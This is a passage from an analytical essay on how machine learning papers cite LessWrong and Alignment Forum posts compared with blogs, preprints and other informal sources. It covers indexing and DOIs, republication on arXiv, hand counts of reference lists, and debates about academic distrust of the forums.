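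Papers use personal blogs in the same ways as these forum posts. Later researchers could test the logit lens before relying on it, as they could with Muon or the Reddit post on NTK-aware scaling. Yudkowsky's essay is more like Chen's explanation of kv-caching, which restates something already established. Christiano's post is closest to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, a broad argument by someone with a strong reputation.

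Forum posts may contain a different mix of work from other informal sources. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research on arXiv. If a larger share of forum posts are arguments that readers cannot easily test, papers may cite forum posts less often even if researchers treat methods from forums and blogs the same way.

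### How many posts there are to cite

Kirchner and colleagues also provide the best available count of forum posts, but they collected the posts on 21 March 2022, more than four years ago.

| Source | Items | How Kirchner and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 28,259 | Every post except those tagged as events |
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 | Every post except those tagged as events |
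| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | Everything on 14 sites they considered relevant |
| arXiv | 707 | Papers on alignment, from existing bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches |

(Their text and their table give slightly different totals for LessWrong. The table has 28,252.)

These numbers give a ratio of three Alignment Forum posts to every arXiv paper on alignment, but they come from very different methods. The forum figure includes almost everything on the site, while the arXiv figure covers only papers that somebody had already picked out. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. It added 4,621 papers, which would put arXiv ahead by more than two to one, but the program was only moderately accurate, so some of those papers probably have little to do with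 alignment.

The two forum figures probably also overlap, because Alignment Forum posts are automatically cross-posted to LessWrong. Kirchner and colleagues used LessWrong only as a baseline, not as a collection of alignment research.

Most LessWrong posts are not research, and their authors never expected anyone to cite them in a paper. People use the site to discuss rationality, review books, ask questions, give advice and think aloud. The logit lens post is among the most technical on the site, but even the pages that link to it include a podcast transcript, a reading list and an application to a research training programme. The Alignment Forum is more focused, but people also post early ideas there to get comments quickly.

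The share of posts that are cited would therefore be a poor measure of trust. Suppose that machine learning papers had cited 100 different LessWrong posts by March 2022. That would be about 0.4% of all posts on the site, which would seem to suggest little trust. But if only 500 posts had contained a method or finding that such a paper could use, the same 100 would be 20% of the usable posts. Nobody has counted how many such posts there were.

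## Indexing, reference formats and republication on arXiv

Citation counts can miss references to forum posts. Databases such as Google Scholar and OpenAlex count a citation only if their software can identify the document it refers to, which is harder for a web page than for a paper. Some authors also republish their posts as arXiv papers, which then receive citations that would otherwise have gone to the posts.

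### From a web page to a counted citation

Four things normally have to happen before a database counts a citation to a web page:

1. The page stays at the same address, or has an identifier that leads to its new one.
2. The page's owner supplies metadata, meaning the title, author and date in a form that software can read.
3. The citing author writes a reference with enough detail to identify the page.
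4. The database matches the reference to the page.

A DOI helps with all four. The publisher registers it and the metadata with an agency such as Crossref, and updates the record if the address changes. An author can paste the DOI into a reference, so the database can match an exact code instead of a title that may be misspelled.

Serious research can be missing from the major databases because it has no DOI. In *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) studied citations to papers on six preprint servers. They excluded several servers that met their other criteria, including the Cryptology ePrint Archive and PhilArchive, because these servers issue no DOIs and the major databases generally don't index them. arXiv does issue DOIs, and they found 97.4% of about 2.6 million arXiv papers in OpenAlex.

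Google Scholar has looser requirements. It crawls the web itself, does not need a DOI, and sometimes creates a bare entry for a work it has found only in other works' reference lists. But if authors cite the same page in different ways, it may create several entries and divide the citations among them.

### DOIs for science blogs

Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, covered 168 blogs in August 2025. It registers DOIs, the identifiers that papers have, for most of their posts and collects citations from Crossref once a week. Crossref also recognises links to a post's ordinary web address, so the archive can find citations made before the post had a DOI. Open Access News, a blog that ran from 2003 to 2010, joined in 2025, and Crossref found 22 citations to its posts.

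The archive found 1,370 citations. Journal articles accounted for 648, other blog posts for 460, preprints and book chapters for 117 each, and conference papers for only 12.

The figure for conference papers is weak evidence that conference authors avoid blogs, because the archive covers blogs from many sciences, and researchers in most of those fields publish mainly in journals. Crossref also finds a citation only if the publisher makes its reference lists openly available and the reference includes a DOI or web address. ICLR does not register its papers with Crossref, and arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite. Even if LessWrong adopted DOIs, Crossref would still miss many of the machine learning papers that cite it.

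Rogue Scholar attributes the rarity of blog citations to researchers' habits rather than technical obstacles. Its figures can't show whether this is right, since they include only citations that its software could find.

### What LessWrong offers authors who want to cite a post

People on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have discussed citation tools since at least 2022. That year, someone working on the two sites said they had almost finished a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, but had shelved it after running into a problem.

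In January 2023, a LessWrong user complained that neither forum made academic citation easy. The user pointed to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, which provides ready-made BibTeX entries. Neel Nanda replied that BibTeX would be easy to add but much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts, which Nanda did not know how to arrange.

The pseudonymous writer gwern did know, having got the website gwern.net into Google Scholar. The method is to put a few invisible tags in each page's code:

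- `citation_title` gives the title.
- `citation_author` gives the author.
- `citation_publication_date` gives the date.
- `citation_fulltext_html_url` gives the address of the full text.
- `citation_fulltext_world_readable` indicates that anyone can read it.

gwern had copied the tags from websites by Michael Nielsen, who had been on Distill's steering committee, and wasn't sure which ones were necessary. gwern also merges duplicate entries in Google Scholar by hand. The tags may therefore not be enough on their own, but they would cost a site like LessWrong very little.

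Another user later asked for a BibTeX tool and guessed, without data, that the lack of one helps explain why policy reports largely ignore research on the two forums. A reviewer of LessWrong's code liked the idea and offered to accept the feature if someone wrote it, but did not know whether posts would also need DOIs. Another commenter doubted that they would, as long as the BibTeX entry gave the title, link and authors. As of 2026, LessWrong does not appear to have a citation button.

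Without a standard reference format, authors write their own entries, and the results vary. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on making language models answer more truthfully, cites at least three forum posts. One entry ends with "In AI Alignment Forum", like an entry for a conference paper. Two others give no venue or web address.

One of these two is for *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, and it also has two authors' names wrong. Lisa Thiergart appears as "Theirgart" and Monte MacDiarmid as "M, M.", probably because the forum showed a username instead of a surname. Crossref could not match any entry with no DOI or address, and a search of the reference list for the forums' names would find only one of the three posts.

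The table compares the main kinds of source.

| Source | DOI | Supplied BibTeX | Scholarly metadata | Edit history | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Numbered versions | Low |
| Distill article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public on GitHub | Low |
| Blog post in Rogue Scholar | Yes | Software can make it from the DOI | Yes | Date of last update | Low, because there is an archive |
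| Other personal blog post | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if the owner adds it | Usually none | The owner can delete it or give up the address |
| Company post | Connectionism has them, the Transformer Circuits Thread does not | Often | Varies | Rarely public | The company can remove it |
| Reddit post | No | No | No | A mark that the author edited it, but not the old text | The author or moderators can remove it |
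| Thread on X | No | No | No | Little or none | The author can delete it, and archived copies often don't work |
| LessWrong or Alignment Forum post | No | No | Apparently not | The editor saves revisions | The author or moderators can remove it |

Forum posts have less support for indexing and citation than Distill articles and many company posts, and about as much as Reddit posts. bloc97's Reddit post on NTK-aware scaling also has no DOI, BibTeX entry or scholarly metadata, but several papers cite it. Without these, a post is harder to cite and its citations are harder to count, but authors who want to use its method can still cite it.

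### Reference rot and missed links

Reference rot happens when a link stops working or leads to a page whose content has changed.

Edits to cited posts are probably a bigger danger on LessWrong than dead links. The site has been running since 2009 and still hosts essays written before it launched, but authors can edit their posts at any time. The GPT-2 steering post, for example, had its section on related work updated after readers commented, and a note pointing to a preprint was added later. Neither change is misleading, but a person who follows an old reference will not see exactly what the citing author saw.

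LessWrong now periodically saves revisions of a post as its author works on it. An ordinary reference to a post does not identify which revision was cited, whereas an arXiv reference can include a version number. Citing an archived copy, as Michels and colleagues do in their review of vibe coding, solves this problem for any website that an archive can capture.

Measuring how many cited pages have vanished requires first finding the links, which is difficult. In *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026) identified 2,338 distinct links by hand in 200 arXiv papers, then tested how many of them software could find in different versions of the same papers.

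| What the software searched | Share of the real links it found | Share of its results that were real links |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text of the PDF | 24% | 53% |
| XML made by GROBID, a common tool for reading scholarly PDFs | 29% | 69% |
| The authors' LaTeX source files | 50% | 74% |
| PDF text plus hidden link data | 81% | 60% |
| All six formats combined | 95% | 19% |

Searching the visible text of PDFs for links works poorly because many PDFs store a web address behind clickable words and never print it. In others, the address runs over two lines, and the software reads only part of it. If forum links resemble the links in this sample, a researcher who searches the text for the forums' addresses will miss about three quarters of the links.

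Estimates of reference rot have the same weakness, because they cover only the links the software found. If hidden links break more or less often than printed ones, the estimate will be wrong, and it's hard to know in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

### The case for putting posts on arXiv

Authors can avoid most of these problems by turning a post into an arXiv paper. A widely discussed 2022 LessWrong post urged more of them to do so. It argued that Google Scholar would then list the work and show its citations, which would attract more readers and therefore more citations. arXiv newsletters would also bring readers, and machine learning authors would find a paper more credible to cite. The post suggested, less confidently, that an arXiv paper would protect an author's claim to have had the idea first.

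The post estimated that submission could take less than an hour if everything went well, but said that most LessWrong posts did not belong on arXiv. Several people replied that, in their experience, submission took more work.

| Original work | Extra work for arXiv | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Post on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours | Accepted; about 57 citations by 2022 |
| Post modelling why people work on agent foundations | 89 hours logged by one author, plus an estimated 20 to 60 by another | Accepted; no citations yet in 2022 |
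| Series from a project on modelling AI risk | A few dozen hours and about $2,000 for editing | Accepted; no citations yet in 2022 |
| Nanda's post on grokking | About $200 to convert it to LaTeX | Rejected twice |
| Series on the safety of brain-like AI | The author hired somebody to convert it | Rejected; now on another server, OSF |

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and the paper classifies the ways this can happen. The paper received seven citations in its first year and 50 more by the time of the discussion. The next two papers in the table had been on arXiv for only about a year. The Goodhart paper also expanded the post considerably, and nobody knows how often researchers would have cited the post without the paper.

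The 89 hours are the best measure of how long conversion takes because the author logged them at the time. The original post had taken perhaps 20 hours to write, not counting the thinking behind it. A co-author thought the new figures, citations and extra text improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins did not.

### What arXiv rejected

Good research can fail to get onto arXiv, as happened with Nanda's post on grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it, but arXiv rejected it.

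Several commenters blamed the formatting. The researcher Dan Hendrycks had heard that one arXiv moderator liked the content, and he advised authors to use the standard layout of a machine learning conference. But arXiv rejected the LaTeX version too, without giving a reason. Nanda gave up for the time being and took this as evidence against the idea that republication is easy. A version of the research later appeared on arXiv, and ICLR accepted it in 2023.

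Other people had no trouble. One made a Word document look like LaTeX, and arXiv accepted it. Another put 28 papers on arXiv without any delays, though none was in computer science. Hendrycks suggested that work which took less than 300 hours probably should not go on arXiv, but the agent foundations paper took about half that and was accepted. These accounts show that arXiv's decisions can be hard to predict, but they come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often it rejects former forum posts.

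Rejected work can still get a DOI from OSF Preprints, part of the service that now hosts the series on brain-like AI. Miura and Sakata found 98.2% of OSF preprints in OpenAlex, but machine learning researchers are much less likely to browse OSF than arXiv.

### arXiv's rules since 2025

In *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced a restriction on review articles and position papers that has since made some posts harder to republish there. According to the technology news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors now have to submit proof that their paper has passed peer review, or arXiv will likely reject it.

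arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of its existing rules. Moderators had never been obliged to accept such papers, but they had made exceptions for work of academic interest, particularly by known researchers. Some forum authors probably benefited from this.

In the 2022 discussion, Hendrycks recommended arXiv's Computers and Society section for conceptual and philosophical posts. That section is part of computer science, so the new practice applies there too. The post's examples of suitable work included long reports on AI timelines and on the risk from power-seeking AI. arXiv might now class a similar report as a position paper or a review.

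Library Learning Space (2026) reported that since 21 January, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough. The change mainly affects academics who are new to arXiv, because independent researchers had no such address and often needed an endorsement already.

AI could now do much of the formatting that once took authors dozens of hours, but authors would have to check its work carefully. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. An author who asks a model to add academic citations to an old post could easily include such references.

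Universities offer another way to get a DOI. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit the review and position papers that arXiv no longer accepts before peer review. This doesn't help the many forum authors who have no university affiliation.

### A post that became a paper

The GPT-2 steering post shows how citations can move from a forum to arXiv. The post appeared in May 2023 and described a way to change what a language model writes without retraining it:

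1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the vectors at one layer.
2. Subtract one set of vectors from the other to get a steering vector: v = h₊ − h₋.
3. When the model reads a new prompt, add a multiple of the steering vector at the same layer: h ← h + c·v.

In one example, GPT-2 XL was given the prompt "I hate you because". Without steering, it called the person a coward. With the Love–Hate vector added before layer 6 and c set to 5, it wrote "you're a wonderful person". According to the post, its examples were usually the best of three outputs, and the opening example was the best of 30.

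Readers treated the post as research straight away. One commenter reported that a Google DeepMind reading group had discussed "this paper" and that people there were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv. One of the authors replied that they were preparing an arXiv version.

The paper followed in August 2023 as *Activation Addition*. Gavin Leech joined the project as a co-author and lists 190 hours of work on it. The team announced the paper in a second forum post, *ActAdd*, saying they had written up the earlier work and added "a few systematic tests". They later changed the paper's title to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

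The paper has stronger evidence than the post. Turner and colleagues tested on 1,000 prompts whether steering made models' output less toxic. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an older model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3. OPT's text also became less fluent. Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, so Turner and colleagues must have added that test after the first version, but references still date the paper to 2023.

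The post still has material missing from the paper, including more than 60 comments. The authors had spent about an hour trying and failing to find a vector that made GPT-2 speak French. A commenter found one, though the resulting French was poor.

Two later papers cite different versions. *Inference-Time Intervention*, first released in June 2023, cites the post, the only version available at the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which shows that some steering vectors make a model broadly harmful, cites only the arXiv paper, under its current title. Two reference lists can't show how often researchers switched, but an author writing in 2026 has little reason to cite the post, since the paper is more complete and easier to find and reference.

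### How republication lowers the forum count

A count of references would record the 2026 citation under arXiv, although the method first appeared on a forum. If this happens often, forum posts will get less credit in such counts than they deserve, even if every researcher trusts them fully.

The size of the effect depends on two proportions. Let r be the share of posts that authors republish, and s the share of a republished post's citations that go to the paper instead. If all posts would otherwise receive equal numbers of citations, then

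share of citations still counted for the posts = 1 − r × s

Suppose 100 forum posts and 100 personal blog posts would each receive ten citations if none were republished as papers. Forum authors republish 40% of their posts and bloggers 10%, and 90% of a republished post's citations go to the paper instead. That leaves 1,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 640 citations to the forum posts and 1,000 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 910 to the blog posts. The measured special discount would be 640 ÷ 910, or about 0.7, even though researchers trusted both kinds of post equally.

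Nobody has measured r or s for either group. Bloggers and Reddit users republish too, as bloc97's move from Reddit to YaRN shows. If they do it as often as forum authors, and citations move at the same rate, republication will not distort the comparison between forums and blogs, but it will still make both look weaker relative to papers than they are.

Authors probably also choose their best work to republish, because republishing takes effort. The posts that remain only on the forum would then be weaker on average, and that alone might explain why they are cited less. arXiv's new practice could also mean that a larger share of the posts that stay on the forum are arguments.

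One remedy is to count works instead of web addresses, so that a post and the paper based on it share their citations. For the steering research, this would mean treating three titles as one project. Software might match the paper's two titles by their shared arXiv number, but it would need other information to link them to the post. Ordinary papers have this problem too. The 2026 paper on emergent misalignment lists one work by Afonin and colleagues twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

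Combining citations to the forum and arXiv versions of a post would give forum authors proper credit for their ideas. It would also hide which version each researcher chose to cite, so anyone studying trust in forums would have to record citations to each version separately.

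## Counts of each kind of source in the same reference lists

No published study appears to count forum posts separately from personal blogs, company posts and social media in machine learning references. The closest large studies measured links in arXiv papers, references to arXiv at one conference, and citations of preprints in journals. A hand count of one interpretability bibliography does count these sources separately, but it covers only 198 works, two of which are forum posts.

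### Links in a million arXiv papers

In *The Rise of Open Science* (2023), Cao, Dodge and colleagues extracted the web links from 1,062,586 computer science, physics and mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 2011 and 2021. About 19% of all the papers contained at least one link, compared with 35% of the computer science papers.

They then trained a language model to classify the links based on the sentence around each one. The three classes were data, methods (such as code and software tools) and supplements, which covered everything else, including personal websites and news stories. When they checked 100 links by hand, the model had classified 95 correctly. In computer science papers, 23% of the links led to data, 45% to methods and 32% to supplements.

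None of these classes corresponds to informal sources. The model would probably have classified a link to Yudkowsky's essay on evidence as a supplement, but it could have classified a link to a Reddit post as a method if the paper used a formula from the post. The share of supplements could therefore be higher or lower than the share of blogs and forums.

Cao and colleagues also counted the websites that the links led to, but reported the most popular ones only for links to data and methods. In computer science, links to methods on GitHub rose from 12 in 2011 to 19,718 in 2021. Links to methods on Hugging Face rose from 13 in 2019 to 673 in 2021.

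Their code is public, so somebody could sort the same links by website and count those to LessWrong, Reddit and the main blogging services. This would count links rather than references, so it would include links in footnotes and miss any reference without a web address, such as two of the three forum posts cited in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The data also end in 2021, before bloc97's Reddit post and Jordan's post on Muon.

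### References to arXiv at CHI

*Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2025) covers the reference lists of 11,542 papers published between 1981 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Oppenlaender searched each reference for the word "arxiv" and counted the matches.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| References per paper | 28.8 | 88.6 |
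| References to arXiv per paper | 0.03 | 4.24 |
| arXiv's share of references | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Longer reference lists account for very little of the rise in arXiv references at CHI. The lists tripled in length after CHI stopped counting references towards its page limit in 2016, but if arXiv's share of references had stayed at its 2015 level, the average paper in 2024 would have had about 0.09 references to arXiv instead of 4.24.

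The rise shows that researchers in human-computer interaction came to accept a kind of source they had almost never cited, whereas citing preprints was already normal in machine learning. The rise does not show how many of the cited works were unreviewed, because authors often cite the arXiv version of a paper that a conference has accepted.

Oppenlaender searched for datasets and code as well, and found that 13.9% of the 2024 papers cited at least one repository such as GitHub. Oppenlaender did not search for blogs, forums or social media. Such a search would be easy to add because the method only needs a list of website names, but it would miss the same incomplete references as a search for links. Oppenlaender also left out footnotes, where some authors put their less formal sources.

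### Preprints cited by journals

A raw count can't show whether researchers avoid a kind of source, because there may simply be little of it to cite. Miura and Sakata dealt with this by comparing how often journals cited preprints with how many preprints were available:

ratio = preprints' share of references ÷ preprints' share of all citable works

A ratio of 1 means that authors cited preprints as often as they would by choosing at random. For example, if preprints made up 20% of citable works but received 1% of references, the ratio would be 0.05. The actual ratios were about 0.05 to 0.1, so journals cited preprints 10 to 20 times less often than random choice would predict, although the ratio had risen steeply since 2014.

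By 2021, nearly 19% of the journal articles cited at least one preprint that no journal had published within two years. Miura and Sakata conclude that whether an article cites a preprint depends less on the preprint's relevance than on trust in preprints as a medium. They point out that this share jumped between 2017 and 2018, soon after Crossref introduced a separate category for preprints. It did not rise in 2021 and 2022, when arXiv was making more of its papers easier to find by giving them DOIs.

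This is weak evidence about trust because it rests on the timing of two events, and the second came during the pandemic, when the ratio had already stopped rising, possibly for other reasons. The calculation also takes little account of relevance. Once the journals had cited a subject category on a preprint server five times in 15 years, every preprint in that category counted as one they might have cited. For a biology journal that occasionally cites machine learning, the uncited preprints would then include thousands that its authors had no reason to read.

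The same ratio would be even harder to interpret for LessWrong, where most posts are not research. The study covers only long-established journals, mainly in biology, so it leaves out machine learning conferences and all web posts.

### A count by hand

In-text citations are not enough for a count by kind, because they often omit the outlet. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites 14 works in a single bracket on early studies of individual neurons. One is "Mordvintsev, 2015", presumably Google's blog post *Inceptionism*, and another is "Cammarata et al., 2020", from Distill. Both look like the conference papers next to them, so telling them apart would require the full references.

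Anthropic's interpretability team keeps full references for its Transformer Circuits articles in a BibTeX file. The first 200 entries in the 2026 file describe 198 works, because two papers appear twice. The team draws references from this file as needed, so a work listed there is not necessarily cited in a particular article.

For comparison, the table also includes the complete reference lists of two of the studies described above, by Cao and colleagues and by Miura and Sakata. Neither is about AI alignment or how to build a language model. The count follows four rules:

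1. Each work counts once, under the outlet named in its reference.
2. If the reference names no outlet, the web address decides.
3. If a work appears twice, only the more formally published version counts.
4. Posts and reports by non-profit organisations count with those by companies.

| Kind of source | Transformer Circuits file | Cao and colleagues | Miura and Sakata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 63 (32%) | 29 (81%) | 20 (71%) |
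| Preprints | 91 (46%) | 5 (14%) | 2 (7%) |
| Distill | 17 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| Company and organisation posts | 8 (4%) | 0 | 3 (11%) |
| Personal blogs and websites | 8 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 2 (1%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reddit and social media | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books and book chapters | 4 (2%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Software, datasets and other | 5 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 3 (11%) |
| Total | 198 | 36 | 28 |

Informal sources are a small part of all three lists. In the Transformer Circuits file, company posts, personal sites and forum posts together make up 9% of the works, about the same share as Distill alone. Papers and preprints make up 78%, even though the team publishes its own research mainly on a website.

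The preprint count overstates the amount of unreviewed work. The file lists the paper on BERT, a language model, as an arXiv preprint, although a conference published it in 2019. Another entry names arXiv but gives a web address at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Many of the 91 preprints would move to the first row if the count used each work's publication history instead of its reference.

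The rules also affect informal sources. The GPT-2 report counts as a company post because its entry names "OpenAI blog", again with a volume, issue and page. DeepMind's Gopher report counts as a preprint because its entry says "Preprint", although the URL leads to a PDF on the company's own storage. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which also appeared as a series of Alignment Forum posts, counts as a preprint because its entry gives the arXiv version.

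### The two forum posts

Both forum posts in the file are by Neel Nanda and collaborators. One is the post on grokking that arXiv rejected twice. The file still lists its LessWrong address, even though ICLR later accepted a version of the research, so a formal paper does not always replace a post in citations. The other is a 2023 Alignment Forum post about an attempt to work out how a language model's neurons recall facts.

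Nanda also co-wrote all three of the Transformer Circuits articles among the 200 entries. The team was therefore citing posts by a former co-author whose work it knew well, which is much weaker evidence that it trusts forums than citing a stranger's post would be.

The same is true of many other informal sources in the file. The next table shows how many works have at least one named author who also wrote one of those three Transformer Circuits articles. This definition of self-citation is broad because it includes work that people did before joining Anthropic.

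| Kind of source | Works | Works with a shared author |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 63 | 1 |
| Preprints | 91 | 6 |
| Distill | 17 | 15 |
| Company posts | 8 | 5 |
| Personal blogs and websites | 8 | 3 |
| Forum posts | 2 | 2 |

Of the 154 papers and preprints, 7 share an author with the Transformer Circuits articles, compared with 10 of the 18 informal sources and 15 of the 17 Distill articles. Much of the difference is due to Chris Olah, who co-wrote all 15 of those Distill articles, the Google post from 2015 and three posts on a personal site.

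One explanation is that researchers are more willing to trust an unreviewed source when they know its author. Another is that the team works on a subject that Olah helped to create, largely on the web, so any thorough bibliography would include the same articles. The count is consistent with both. It would help to check whether an interpretability group that hasn't worked with Olah or Nanda also cites them.

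Five of the eight personal sources are by other people. They include Michael Nielsen's essay *Thought as a Technology*, Jay Alammar's visual explanation of language models, Jacob Steinhardt's essay on how future systems will differ from current ones, and gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long argument on a personal website. Anthropic's team was evidently willing to cite gwern, a pseudonymous author with no institution, much as the Qwen team was willing to credit bloc97.

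The lists contain eight personal sources and two forum posts, but these counts are too small to establish a fourfold preference for blogs. Reclassifying one personal source as a forum post would lower the ratio from 4 to about 2.3. Five of the personal sources also date from 2016 or earlier, before the Alignment Forum existed, and most of the 200 entries are from before 2023. The counts may therefore describe the team's early habits better than its current ones.

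### Sources missing from reference lists

The reference list by Cao and colleagues contains no informal sources. Their footnotes link to three, which this count excludes: a White House fact sheet, a page by the US National Science Foundation and a page about a machine learning reproducibility challenge.

They also adapted a search pattern from the forum Stack Overflow to find web addresses in the papers. They name the site and print the whole pattern in an appendix, but they don't include the site in the reference list or link to the original answer. Every later result depended on finding the links correctly. They tested the pattern, found that it cut some addresses short, and corrected 62,040 of them.

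This is a single case, but it shows that a paper can rely on forum content that a count of references would miss. Papers often cite code by name in the text, which need not mean that the authors were embarrassed by the source. If researchers treat short technical answers as tools rather than publications, reference counts will understate the influence of forums that mostly contain such answers. This problem probably affects Stack Overflow more than LessWrong, whose posts are more like essays.

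Miura and Sakata list their web sources formally. Their bibliography has three organisation posts, which are announcements by arXiv and Crossref and a report by Publons, a company that tracked peer review. They cite the announcements for changes that arXiv and Crossref made themselves, so the original announcement is the natural source, as it is for the posts that introduced new terms.

### Why these lists are not a sample

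The three lists were chosen because they are available and show different citation habits, not drawn at random. The Transformer Circuits file is especially likely to contain forum posts because its authors work on AI safety, some of them write on the forums, and their website has no outside editor who might object to an informal reference.

Judging by titles and abstracts, about 8% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 were about AI safety, up from 0.3% of those at the main machine learning conferences in 2019. A random sample of machine learning reference lists would therefore come mostly from papers with little reason to cite either forum. The other two lists can't substitute for such a sample because they come from studies of academic publishing, which would rarely need to cite a forum post about neural networks.

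The sample would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one reference in 1,000 is to a forum post and that each paper has 50 references. A hundred papers would then contain about five forum posts, too few for a useful comparison with blogs. Finding about 100 would take 2,000 papers. Software could do the first search, but people would have to check the references that name no outlet and record which authors were citing themselves or their colleagues.

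## Whether forum posts are discounted more than other informal sources

People who know both the forums and academic machine learning have argued for years about whether researchers distrust LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They mostly offer opinions, and they usually compare forum posts with papers rather than with blogs. Counting citations, even across thousands of reference lists, would not show whether researchers distrust the forums.

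### The case for a special discount

Jan Brauner, who wrote the 2022 LessWrong post urging authors to use arXiv, said that a machine learning paper gains more credibility from citing arXiv papers than forum posts. A commenter added that some authors want outsiders to take their work at face value, without associating it with "a somewhat weird group like LW or AF folks".

Brauner's remark and the comment are both opinions, and only the comment clearly points to forum posts being discounted more than other informal sources. Brauner compared forum posts with preprints, so the remark would be just as true if researchers distrusted all informal sources equally. The commenter's worry would not apply to most personal blogs, because they don't carry a group's name.

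The best first-hand account is Hobbhahn (2022), *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, which describes conversations with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. In Hobbhahn's experience, doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even those only on arXiv. This is evidence that academics discount informal sources in general, but it doesn't show whether they discount forum posts more than other informal sources. Hobbhahn also lists three texts that worked especially well to send to academics, and one of them, *AGI safety from first principles*, is on the Alignment Forum.

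David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in a LessWrong comment that the site had endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". Krueger wrote that machine learning researchers see this and conclude that LessWrong's users are at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which beginners are most overconfident. Krueger was describing other people's perceptions, and thought that more precise definitions could rescue many of the arguments.

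If Krueger is right, a sound forum post could lose credit because of weaker posts on the same site. This discount would be specific to forums, since a personal blogger is answerable only for their own posts.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the field's separation from universities, quotes Krueger's comment and a similar one from Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard. Saphra compared academics' past suspicion of the alignment community to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". But Saphra also said safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so the suspicion may have faded.

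### Krueger's argument for publishing

Krueger made a related argument in a 2023 LessWrong post, which recounts several conversations with safety researchers outside universities. When Krueger urged them to publish at machine learning conferences, they objected that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

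Krueger replied that strangers might have useful expertise, and suggested, perhaps half in jest, that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess. Krueger also offered what the post calls a cynical interpretation, that avoiding formal publication protects authors from competition. Anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them, and more experienced researchers are less likely to show that their work is wrong. In a footnote, Krueger denied accusing anyone of bad motives.

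Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes mainly online, disagreed. He argued that the claim that academics don't read blog posts was obviously false, since many reviewed machine learning papers come with a blog post for a wider audience. He also thought that preparing work for conferences could halve the amount of research some people did. He believed his own posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than formal papers would have in the same time.

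This is a reasonable reply to Krueger but a poor argument against the claim that forum posts are discounted more than other informal sources, because academics could read blogs and still avoid the forums. A blog post that accompanies a paper is also unusual, because a reader who likes the post can cite the paper. The logit lens is a better counterexample, because researchers outside the forums have cited the original forum post.

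Another commenter, who writes for both journals and the forums, thought that forum authors often publish unclear posts and overestimate their progress. The commenter believed reviewers would quickly find that some of the work repeated research its authors had never heard of. By contrast, someone who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong wanted other fields to copy the forum, because public comments arrive much sooner than reviews.

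If many forum posts are unclear or repetitive, researchers have good reason to cite them less. That would not be a discount specific to forums, because researchers would have the same reason not to cite those posts if they appeared on a blog.

### Scholarly criticism of the community

Ahmed and colleagues make a more academic case for caution in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups are interested in effective altruism, threats to humanity's existence, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

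Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold this community together:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- safety research
- prize competitions

They conclude that outsiders need to understand a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims" before evaluating those claims. A critic who accepts this might reasonably be more suspicious of a forum post than of a stranger's blog post, particularly if the forum post argues that AI is dangerous.

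However, Ahmed and colleagues were studying the community, not how machine learning researchers choose their references. They also note that its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Readers who distrust the members should distrust their arXiv papers too, and moving a post from the forum to a blog would make little difference.

The article appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose editors were also suspicious of mainstream publications. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes their introduction, where they argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer science publications can contain. A reader who agreed with the whole issue would have reason to discount company posts and conference papers along with forum posts.

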